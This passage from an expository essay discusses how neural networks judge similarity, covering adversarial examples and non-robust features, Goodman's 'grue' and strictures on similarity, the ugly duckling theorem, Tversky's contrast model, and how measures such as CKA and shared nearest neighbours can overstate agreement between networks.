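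Both readings of the dispute leave open whether networks group cases by features that unite them. Elephants have elephant skin in any setting, so a network that recognises them by it relies on a feature that does unite them, although it will misclassify a cat shown with elephant skin. The experiments do show that a network and a person can both classify the same photographs accurately while using different evidence.

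### Features that people cannot see

Some of that evidence is invisible to people. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network mislabel it. In an early case from 2013, described in Communications of the ACM, researchers at Google led a network to classify a yellow school bus as an ostrich. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such alterations work because they change features that predict the label, whereas many researchers regarded the errors as glitches.

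They call a useful feature robust if it remains useful after the worst alteration that an adversary is allowed to make:

E[ min over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. A floppy ear is a robust sign of a dog, because tiny changes to the pixels can't hide it. A faint pattern across the whole image may be just as good a sign, but a tiny change can erase it or replace it with the pattern of another class. Snow is robust in this sense too, so robust features can still be incidental.

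To test whether non-robust features are useful, the researchers took the following steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target category. In one version they picked it at random, and in another they used a fixed rule (every dog might become a "cat").
3. They altered the photograph slightly until the classifier gave it the target label. To a person, it still showed a dog.
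4. They replaced the correct label with the target, so that the picture of a dog now had the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on normal, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network's training pictures look mislabelled to a person. Yet the network classified 63.3% of the normal photographs correctly in the random version and 43.7% in the fixed-rule version, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on the original photographs reached 95.3%.

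The fixed rule makes the result stronger evidence because it labels every dog "cat", so a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call normal dogs cats. The network could recognize normal cats only by learning the faint "cat" pattern that the alteration had added to the dogs and finding the same pattern in normal photographs of cats. Although the visible features predicted the training labels perfectly, the network learned enough from the invisible ones to be right 43.7% of the time.

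In a 2020 review of the debate, Buckner reports Eric Wallace's objection that the first classifier had learned from correct labels, and that the alterations may have passed what it learned on to the second network. Ilyas and his co-authors accept this description, but reply that the alterations could only pass on information about non-robust features, which is what they set out to show.

A more important limit here is that the normal test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. The experiment shows that the invisible features predict well within CIFAR-10, but not that they would keep predicting with a different camera or in a different country, so it leaves open whether they are uniting or incidental.

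The experiment also complicates the argument from agreement between networks. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks have learned the same non-robust features. In support, they trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Networks can therefore agree partly because of features that no person would use to compare the images.

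### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples are glitches. The standard method of making them changes the pixels in whatever direction moves the classifier towards the target label. If the target is "plane", this may turn the picture slightly blue, since planes usually appear against the sky, and the altered image then has a feature that real pictures of planes tend to have.

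To avoid such hints, he looked for alterations that would fool one classifier while ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting values, still gave the correct label. The quantity that his method minimised was:

loss of the target classifier on the wrong label + average loss of the ten others on the correct label

His examples fooled the classifier 99.3% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. The figure was 82.5% for standard adversarial examples with the same limit on the size of the change. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to assign the new labels. A network trained on standard adversarial examples got 33.2% of the normal photographs right, and one trained on his examples got 2.8%. The second network had mostly learned from what the pictures visibly showed, so it applied the wrong labels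 consistently.

He also built a case in which the fragility came from fitting wrong labels and could not have come from faint patterns in the images. Each image was all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could have told the two kinds apart even after very large changes to the pixels. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabeled ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a tiny alteration.

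Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens their account, since a new network learns nothing from the same examples that fail to fool other networks. The two sides mostly agree. Nakkiran himself concludes that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others don't, and that which kind a researcher finds depends on how the examples are constructed. His reply shows that not every odd response of a network reveals something about the data, but the original finding that networks learn invisible, predictive features still stands.

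*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the definition of "useful" instead. It proposes measuring a feature's usefulness across several training methods, because a feature might help with one method without being useful in general.

### The puzzle of "grue"

The question of whether a feature is real just because it predicts is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about scientific reasoning. Buckner (2020) uses the puzzle in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* to explain what is at stake. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time t, or blue after it. If t is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colors for emeralds after t.

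It is tempting to reply that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it. But suppose that someone grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", meaning blue before t or green after it. For that person, "green" would be the artificial word, because it would mean grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying and reasoning, which may be an accident of history. (He also attacked the notion of similarity itself.)

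The same problem arises whenever two features, such as "wolf" and "animal on snow", fit all of a network's training data. The snow case is easier than Goodman's, because a single photograph of a husky on snow would distinguish the two features, whereas no emerald examined before t can distinguish "green" from "grue". But in both cases, the choice between the features has to depend on something besides the data.

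The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity. On his account, green things look alike to people because noticing green helped their ancestors survive, which gives people some reason to trust that sense. Which things a network treats as similar depends on its design and training rather than on evolution, so Quine's reason for trust doesn't apply, but the network also isn't bound by the limits of human eyes and brains. Quine expected mature sciences to replace everyday similarity with whatever properties led to successful theories.

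### Artefacts of processing

Buckner argues that people debating adversarial examples have wrongly considered only two options, real patterns and random noise. A feature that humans can't see could also be an artefact, a regular and repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, predicts where the light source is, but its shape depends on the lens, and nobody standing in the scene would see it there.

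Buckner's closest mathematical analogy is the Gibbs phenomenon. An engineer can approximate a signal that jumps from low to high by adding many smooth waves. Near the jump, the sum always overshoots the true value. More waves make the overshoot narrower, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot reliably marks the position of the jump but misstates the height of the signal. He points out that it could therefore help someone timing a heartbeat but mislead someone measuring its voltage to set a pacemaker.

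But a feature can be real even if people can't perceive it. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three, and some birds look dull to people but vivid to one another. Networks may also detect real patterns that people can't. Buckner speculates that the program AlphaFold predicts protein shapes so well partly because it uses patterns spread along the whole protein chain that nobody can grasp intuitively.

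To tell the two apart, he suggests first cataloguing the types of invisible feature and the design choices that produce them. Another test is triangulation: analysing the same data with very different methods and trusting the features that keep appearing. Triangulation is also the best reason to take agreement between networks seriously, but it works only if the methods differ in whatever produces the artefact. Most image networks learn by similar procedures from similar photographs, so they could share artefacts.

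A more demanding test is to change a feature and see whether what it predicts also changes. Buckner recalls a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual disturbance he gets with migraines. The disturbance perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but stopping it with medicine would not have changed the trees. If changing a feature of a protein changes how the protein folds, the feature is unlikely to be a mere artefact. Buckner thinks it may be too strict to require this test of every science, since some manage with patterns that hold up across many situations.

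His distinction is useful because calling a feature "real" can mean either that it belongs to the object in the image or that it predicts what someone wants to know. An artefact specific to one make of scanner could predict a disease for years, then fail when the hospital switches to another make.

### Right answers from the wrong structure

Two arguments from 2025, one of them about orbits, extend the worry from single features to how a network organises what it has learned. Kepler described the paths of the planets geometrically. Newton explained them with a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, and the same law covers a falling apple. This force makes the apple and the Moon alike, though they have little in common for someone who knows only the shapes of their paths.

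Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on the paths of planets, then gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. A network organised around Newton's law should extrapolate in ways that fit the law. This one predicted the paths very accurately but did not tend to extrapolate that way. The researchers also searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, and the one they found made no physical sense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure persisted even after training on 20 billion tokens (small units of data).

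*From Kepler to Newton* accepts this result but attributes it to the network's inductive biases, which it argues guide the model of the world that a transformer learns. If that is right, the experiment shows a fault in one way of training, and a network trained differently might learn the force. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who concludes that networks can never learn such laws. It gives less support to the claim that prediction is enough, because the network already predicted well and the improvement would have to come from something else. The task was also narrow, and a single law would be more useful to a network that also had to predict tides, falling apples and the paths of rockets.

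The other argument is the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They oppose the belief that representations improve as networks grow, and cite Huh and colleagues as one source of that belief. The hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to break up information that belongs together and tangle it with other information.

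Two networks can give the same outputs for two photographs even if only one network represents the photographs as similar. Suppose one layer of a network has separate coordinates for "husky on snow" and "husky on grass", and the next layer adds them to detect huskies. The two photographs have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. A second network has one coordinate for huskies on any ground, so the similarity is 1. Both networks output 1 for both photographs. For a husky on sand, the second network still outputs 1, but the first outputs 0 because it has no coordinate for that combination.

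*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which supports the hypothesis, makes the general point that two representations can match on all the observed data and still disagree once someone intervenes to change the circumstances. Researchers could easily miss the fault. Kumar and colleagues note that studies of representations mostly look at the final layer, and studies of a network's inner workings often examine one neuron or a small group. In the example, the final layer looks orderly, and each coordinate has a clear meaning on its own.

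The argument from many tasks is one reply. A fractured network needs another coordinate for each new background, so varied data should favour a single coordinate for all huskies. Mahner and colleagues also found that the dimensions vision networks share most widely tend to group objects by kind, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't fracture everything. Large networks could still be fractured, because a network with billions of parameters has room for a great many separate coordinates, and a dimension that groups most huskies together may leave out the ones on sand.

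## The view that similarity depends on a chosen respect

Huh and colleagues and their critics both assume that a network can be right or wrong about whether two photographs are alike. On the third view, that question has no answer until someone specifies the respect in which to compare them. If nobody has said whether species or background matters, a network that groups the husky and wolf photographs by background has not made a mistake.

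### Goodman's strictures

Goodman, the philosopher behind "grue", made the classic case for this view in his early 1970s essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He compares similarity to motion. "The train is moving" is incomplete until one says what it is moving relative to, and "these two are similar" is incomplete until one says in what respect. Naming a frame of reference completes the claim about motion, but naming the respect makes the word "similar" superfluous, because "these two are similar in being huskies" just means that both are huskies.

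His examples show how quickly the relevant respect can change. At an airport check-in desk, a passer-by may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about their destination. Of three glasses, the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to someone thirsty, the first and third are alike.

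Goodman argues that even simple qualities that vary along a single scale, such as musical pitch, can be put in more than one order. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave higher, but one can reasonably ask whether the two Cs are more alike.

Another of his arguments applies to learning from examples. Suppose several measurements lie on a straight line. Wherever the next one falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones, so it will resemble them in some way. "The future will be like the past" is therefore true whatever happens, so it predicts nothing. Likewise, whichever label a classifier gives a new photograph, the photograph will in some respect resemble the training examples with that label.

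Goodman also shows that likeness between pairs does not guarantee a feature common to the group. He imagines three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Every two discs share a colour, but no colour is on all three. Cosine similarity can't distinguish these discs from three that do have a colour in common. With one coordinate per colour, Goodman's discs have the vectors (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Three discs that are all half red, with blue, yellow and green as their other halves, also have a cosine similarity of 0.5 for every pair. A tight cluster of photographs may therefore have no single feature common to all of them, and we can't tell this from the table of similarities.

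### The ugly duckling theorem

Measuring similarity by counting shared properties still requires choosing a respect. Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that if every possible property counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

The theorem treats a property as a grouping, the set of things that have it. The husky on snow, the wolf on snow and the husky on grass can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groupings, because each photograph can be in or out. The husky on snow and the wolf on snow are together in two of these, the grouping of just those two and the grouping of all three. Each of the other pairs is also together in two groupings, so by this count all three pairs are equally alike.

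Among n things, any two appear together in exactly 2^(n−2) groupings, because each of the other n − 2 things can be either in or out. With 1000 photographs, every pair therefore shares 2^998 properties. Goodman gives the same count in his seventh stricture.

Unequal weights break the tie. In the table, the second-to-last column gives weight only to the grouping "husky", and the last column only to "snow". Each column shows the total weight of the groupings that contain both photographs.

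| Pair | All 8 groupings weigh 1 | "Husky" weighs 3, "snow" 1 | "Husky" weighs 1, "snow" 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow, wolf on snow | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Husky on snow, husky on grass | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Wolf on snow, husky on grass | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out any of the eight groupings because it seems contrived is already a choice of weights, since it gives that grouping a weight of zero. This applies even to the grouping that contains only the wolf on snow and the husky on grass, which nobody has a use for. Goodman considers counting only the important properties and replies that importance varies with context and interests.

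The theorem shows that judgements of likeness depend on weights, and that counting can't supply those weights. It doesn't show that all such judgements are arbitrary. A trained network does have such weights, because its vector has a few thousand coordinates of different sizes and leaves out nearly all of the possible groupings. The theorem leaves open whether anything makes one set of weights better than another.

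### Nature as a source of weights

One answer is that the world supplies the respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than people's interests. Chemical elements are the usual example. Quine argued that people expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue because green emeralds, unlike grue ones, form a kind. He admitted that the general notions of kind and similarity had a doubtful standing in science. He expected scientific standards to replace people's evolved sense of similarity, and in a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes those standards as less immediate but more objective.

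The philosopher Richard Boyd later proposed an explanation of why some kinds are so useful. On his view, many kinds are families of properties that occur together because of an underlying mechanism. Shared ancestry and breeding keep a husky's coat, build and temperament together, so knowing that two animals are huskies helps to predict properties that nobody has checked. No such mechanism gives things photographed on a Tuesday other properties in common. This difference is a good reason to prefer some respects to others even before asking a particular question.

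Natural kinds can rule out contrived groupings, but they don't settle the case of the three photographs. Snow is as real a kind as the husky, and it also supports predictions, about temperature and footing. A photograph usually shows things of several kinds, so someone still has to say which of them the comparison is about.

### How comparison supplies a respect

People often understand "John is like Bill" without being told in what respect. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) try to explain how. They quote Goodman's description of similarity as "a pretender, an imposter, a quack" and accept that similarity varies a great deal. But they argue that it varies in an orderly way, because comparing two things helps determine which respects count.

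In one experiment, 24 students each saw pairs of drawings and listed what the two had in common and how they differed. One drawing in each pair could usually be read in two ways, such as a shape with either three or four prongs. The other drawing was clear, and it suggested each reading half of the time. For each ambiguous drawing, an average of 15.75 descriptions followed the reading that the clear drawing suggested, and 4.86 followed the opposite one. Students tended to see three prongs when the clear drawing had three and four when it had four, so the comparison partly determined which properties they compared.

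Medin and colleagues also object that Goodman treats a similarity as a match on one property. People usually combine many properties, and how they combine them affects the result. A claim of similarity can also be useful because it is open-ended. Told that quaggas are similar to zebras, a person would probably guess that quaggas have hooves but be less sure about stripes, since hooves go along with many other properties of zebras. (The three psychologists offer this as an intuition, with no data behind it.)

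This is a convincing answer to the charge that "similar" is an empty word, but it is also a concession, because it makes the respects depend on which things are being compared. It also doesn't carry over easily to embeddings. A network normally computes each photograph's vector separately, so how it represents an ambiguous shape can't depend on the photograph it is later compared with. In a model that processes both photographs together, it could.

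### Tversky's contrast model

The psychologist Amos Tversky gave the role of weights an exact form. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each object as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, their similarity is:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Shared features raise the similarity and distinctive ones lower it.

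For the three photographs, let θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5, and let the prominence of a set be the sum of the prominences of its features. If each species feature has a prominence of 1 and each background feature has a prominence of 2, the two photographs on snow score 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, while the two photographs of huskies score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the species features have a prominence of 2 and the background features 1, the photographs on snow score −1 and the photographs of huskies score 1.

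The model can predict people's ratings reasonably well. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, and another 40 list the features of each vehicle. A version of the model that used only the lists, including how often people mentioned each feature, made predictions that had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. So people's similarity judgements have a good deal of structure that the model can predict from the features people list.

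Similarity judgments also depend on how the question is asked. Tversky asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and 67% chose the Germanys. He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70% chose the Germanys. The Germanys had more well-known features, both shared and distinctive. People seem to give more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference.

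People also rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Cosine similarity cannot reproduce this asymmetry, because the cosine of the angle between two vectors is the same in both directions. The contrast model allows for it, since α can be larger than β, which gives more weight to the features peculiar to the first country.

Tversky argued that how similar two things seem depends on the other objects in view. When people chose the country most like Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% Hungary. He explained that people group the countries by political system when Poland is on the list, which at the time put Austria with Sweden, and by geography when Norway is.

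Vote splitting could explain much of this shift more simply. People who think that a Nordic country is most like Austria have one option in the first list and two in the second, so Norway can take votes from Sweden without anyone changing their mind. Sweden lost 35 percentage points, and Norway received 26% of the choices. In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) ran preregistered repeats of Tversky's experiments with faces and countries and found a smaller shift in choices. They also asked people to rank all the options, which shows whether Sweden moves relative to Hungary and so removes the effect of split votes. With rankings, the average effect across four studies was indistinguishable from zero, although one study with faces still found a clear effect.

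The effect of context is therefore less certain than its fame suggests. The result about the two Germanys doesn't have this problem, because both groups chose between the same two pairs. Medin and colleagues also cite a study in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when someone mentioned pets.

### The same information, opposite neighbours

In a network, the sizes of the coordinates act as the weights. The toy network represented the husky on snow as (1, 2), the wolf on snow as (−1, 2) and the husky on grass as (1, −2), with species first and background second. Dividing the background coordinate by 4 gives (1, 0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Each of these vectors has a squared length of 1.25, so the cosine similarities are:

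- husky on snow and wolf on snow: (−1 + 0.25) / 1.25 = −0.6, where it was 0.6
- husky on snow and husky on grass: (1 − 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.6, where it was −0.6

The nearest neighbour of the husky on snow is now the other husky. More generally, if the background coordinate has size b and the species coordinate has size 1, the cosine between the two photographs on snow is (b² − 1) / (b² + 1), and the cosine between the two huskies is the negative of that. The photographs therefore group by species when b is less than 1 and by background when b is greater than 1.

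The rescaling loses no information. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, so multiplying its background weight by 4 gives every photograph exactly the score it had before. A probe could read both properties from either set of vectors. Two networks can thus contain the same information and give the same outputs while their vectors group the photographs in completely different ways.

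### Cosines that training leaves open

One might expect training to settle the sizes of the coordinates. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that it sometimes doesn't. They study a simple linear model of the sort that recommends films. Its data are a table X, with a row for each user and a column for each film, that records who watched what. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ comes close to X. A row of XA is the vector of one user, a row of B is the vector of one film, and the model's prediction for the two is their inner product. One common training objective is to minimise:

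‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The first part of the loss is the prediction error, and the second discourages large values, with a strength set by λ. Both parts depend on A and B only through the product ABᵀ, so multiplying the columns of A by any non-zero numbers and dividing the matching columns of B by the same numbers changes neither the predictions nor the loss. For example, a user vector (3, 1) and a film vector (1, 2) give a prediction of 3 + 2 = 5. Multiplying the user's second coordinate by 4 and dividing the film's by 4 gives (3, 4) and (1, 0.5), and the prediction is still 5.

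The cosines between films do change, as they did for the huskies. In the extreme case where the vectors have as many coordinates as there are films, one choice of scale gives any two different films a cosine similarity of exactly 0, although the model still makes the same recommendations. The researchers also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three reasonable choices of scale for a single trained model produced very different tables of similarity.

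A slightly different objective removes the freedom to rescale. Its penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), applies to the users' and the films' vectors separately, so stretching one and shrinking the other changes the loss, and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues point out that uniqueness doesn't guarantee good cosines, and leave open whether these match what people mean by similar films. They suggest training on cosine similarity from the start, or comparing the rows of XABᵀ, which don't depend on the choice of scale.

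The proof covers only linear models. The three researchers don't demonstrate the problem in deep networks, but they expect it to be as bad or worse there, because training usually combines several penalties and may apply different ones to different layers. These penalties may well fix the scale of each coordinate. They would then determine the cosines, but engineers chose their settings to improve predictions, without considering which inputs should count as alike.

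In language models, the cosine between two vectors can depend on an unwanted respect, such as how common a word is. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared the vectors of two uses of the same word with the same meaning. The cosine fell by about 0.01 for each doubling of the word's frequency, so it would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common as another. Someone searching for passages with the same meaning has no reason to want this difference.

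### Networks that take the respect as an input

If similarity requires a respect, the user can supply one. Tversky's model already allows this. When someone asks how similar English and French are with respect to sound, every feature unrelated to sound gets a weight of zero. Conditional similarity models for images or text also take the respect as an input, so they can give the same two photographs a high score for one respect and a low score for another.

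In one design, the network computes a single vector for each photograph and keeps a list of weights, or mask, for each respect. It multiplies each vector by the mask before taking the cosine. The toy vectors of the two huskies have a cosine similarity of 1 with the mask (1, 0) and −1 with the mask (0, 1). The network learns the masks from comparisons such as "in species, this photograph is closer to that one than to the other". In another design, the network takes a written instruction as input along with the photograph or passage, so the vector itself depends on the respect.

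Masks work only if the respects have separate coordinates. Suppose a network stores species plus background in one coordinate and species minus background in the other. The husky on snow becomes (3, −1), the wolf on snow (1, −3) and the husky on grass (−1, 3). The husky on snow still has a cosine of 0.6 with the wolf and −0.6 with the other husky, and a probe can still recover the species by averaging the two coordinates. But keeping either coordinate alone puts the husky on snow closer to the wolf than to the other husky. To compare the animals by species, the network would have to learn a new combination of the coordinates, which a mask can't provide.

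Whatever the design, the choice of a respect is limited to properties that the network's vectors preserve. If a classifier maps all dogs to a single point, no instruction can make it compare two of them by breed.

### Room for error

On this view, a network can still be wrong about similarity once a respect has been chosen, even though its neighbours will always be alike in some respect. In Goodman's example of the glasses, if the question is which liquids are safe to drink, it is a mistake to group the acid with the water. Similarly, a train's speed depends on the frame of reference, but an observer who has picked a frame can still measure the speed wrongly.

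A network can represent the chosen property incorrectly. Suppose a coordinate meant to represent species actually responds to snow. Comparing photographs by that coordinate alone will group the husky on snow with the wolf, and rescaling will not fix this. A network can also represent both species and background correctly but give the wrong one more weight. Rescaling does fix that error, as it did in the toy network. The two errors can look the same in a list of nearest neighbours, but testing a probe on photographs that break the link between species and background can help to tell them apart.

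Training often sets the respect in which things are compared without anyone noticing. When the labels are "husky" and "wolf", a classifier that labels a husky on snow as a wolf is wrong by the standard of its own task. A network that learned without labels and groups the same photographs by background has not failed at any stated task, and whether its grouping is a fault depends on what someone uses it for. The convergence that Huh and his co-authors describe also depends on a particular respect, which is how often observations occur together. Two networks can be right or wrong about that, but the answer may not help someone who wants to know about similarity in another respect.

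Someone has to name the respect before looking at the neighbours. Otherwise a defender of the network can search for any property the neighbours share, and the ugly duckling theorem guarantees that there will be one. At worst, the defender can say that the photographs are alike in having nearby vectors, which is true but uninformative, like Goodman's remark that all letter a's are alike in being a's.

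## Does agreement between networks show shared structure?

A photograph's neighbours in one network don't show whether the network learned a real regularity or an accident of its training data. Comparing networks might help. If separately trained networks keep placing the same cases together, as Huh and colleagues report, something outside each of them presumably explains it. This argument requires a measure of agreement and some idea of what score it would give for networks with nothing in common.

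### Two formulas for agreement

Suppose two networks process the same n inputs. Let X be a table with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate of one network's vectors, and let Y be the same kind of table for the other network. In both, subtract from each column its average. The usual form of centered kernel alignment, linear CKA, is then:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is also the cosine similarity of two lists, which is easier to picture. The first list contains the inner product of every two rows of X, including each row with itself, and the second contains the same inner products for Y.

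The formula for mutual nearest neighbours is:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

N_X(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in the first network, N_Y(i) is the corresponding set in the second network, and the bars denote the number of inputs the two sets share.

A small example with four photographs, one for each combination of husky or wolf with snow or grass, shows what these scores can miss. A background-heavy network represents each photograph with a species coordinate of 1 or −1 and a background coordinate of 2 or −2. A species-heavy network uses 2 or −2 for species and 1 or −1 for background. A background-only network has no species coordinate.

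| Compared with the background-heavy network | Linear CKA | Shared neighbours (k = 1) | Can a probe read the species? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species-heavy network | 0.47 | 0 | Yes |
| Background-only network | 0.97 | 1 | No |

By both measures, the background-heavy network is much more similar to the network that can't tell a husky from a wolf than to the one that contains exactly the same information. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most, and here they vary most with the background. The nearest neighbours also depend on the background.

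### Measures that disagree

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed two requirements for similarity measures in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021). A measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested measures against these requirements using BERT, an early language model from Google.

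To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the vectors varied least, and trained a probe to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERTs trained from different random starting values. Measured with CKA, the change passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Measured with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other and measures the remaining gap, it passed the threshold after they had deleted 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

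A third measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), finds combinations of coordinates in one network that correlate with combinations in the other. It crossed its threshold earliest, at 55% of the components, but it failed on specificity. PWCCA measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs that differed only in their starting values than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. A researcher could therefore conclude that the two networks had learned very different things or much the same things, depending on whether they used PWCCA or CKA.

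In a larger comparison by Ding and colleagues, the Procrustes distance did consistently well. It isn't necessarily the right measure for every purpose, because two networks can differ in many ways at once. On one set of tests with unfamiliar data, none of the measures in the comparison predicted differences in performance better than chance.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) built *ReSi*, a benchmark for 24 such measures that covers 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. They point out that there is no general ground truth for similarity between networks, since networks may differ in accuracy, robustness or how much they rely on texture rather than shape. Goodman's point about similarity therefore applies to networks as well as to photographs, and each of the benchmark's six tests specifies the respect in which networks are compared. One test checks whether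 networks with similar vectors also give similar answers, and another checks whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones.

### What unrelated networks score

If someone compares two networks on only two photographs, CKA is always 1, whatever the networks learned. Centring leaves only the distance between the two photographs in each network, and one distance is always proportional to another.

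A milder form of this problem affects real comparisons. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić work out what happens when two sets of vectors are random and unrelated. The numerator of CKA depends on the covariance between each coordinate of one network and each coordinate of the other. In a finite sample, these covariances are rarely exactly zero. If the coordinates have a variance of 1 and don't correlate with one another, the average square of each covariance is 1/(n − 1). With d₁ coordinates in one network and d₂ in the other, the expected total is:

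d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

After dividing by the terms in the denominator, the baseline for two sets of n random vectors with d coordinates each is roughly d / (n + d). When d is much smaller than n, this is close to d/n, so the baseline grows in proportion to width over sample size. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.11 for 128 coordinates, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096.

This happens because random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles to one another, so each network's list of inner products has large entries where an input is paired with itself and small ones everywhere else. The large entries fall in the same places in both lists, which makes the lists look alike. Vectors from trained networks usually vary mainly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower than that of random vectors of the same width. It still rises with width. Among vision networks from the same families,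 tested on the same 1,024 images, the chance level had a correlation of 0.88 with the networks' combined width.

CKA can be inflated even when two networks really do agree. Gröger and colleagues show that when two networks share part of a random signal, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get wider, even if the true value is 0.25. Larger models tend to have wider vectors, so a study that holds the number of inputs fixed may find that agreement rises with model size only because the vectors are wider.

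The shared-neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being a neighbour in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01, however wide the vectors are.

Depth can also inflate both measures. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Networks with 24 and 32 layers give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 50. The inflation is greater for deeper models, but it grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

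### Shuffling the inputs

To correct for both problems, Gröger and his co-authors estimate the chance level directly:

1. They score every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that the vector for a photograph of a husky might now line up with the caption of a lorry. Every layer gets the same shuffle.
3. They score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
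4. They repeat the shuffle 200 to 500 times and set a threshold, t, that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
5. They convert the original score to (score − t) / (1 − t), or to 0 if it is below t.

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.56 if it is 0.1. Since the procedure takes the best pair of layers after every shuffle, the threshold includes the advantage that deeper models get from having more pairs to choose from.

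They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, using 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they correlated the agreement between models with the language model's ability. They used fewer models for the Procrustes measure because it is slow to compute.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
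| CKA corrected for self-similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

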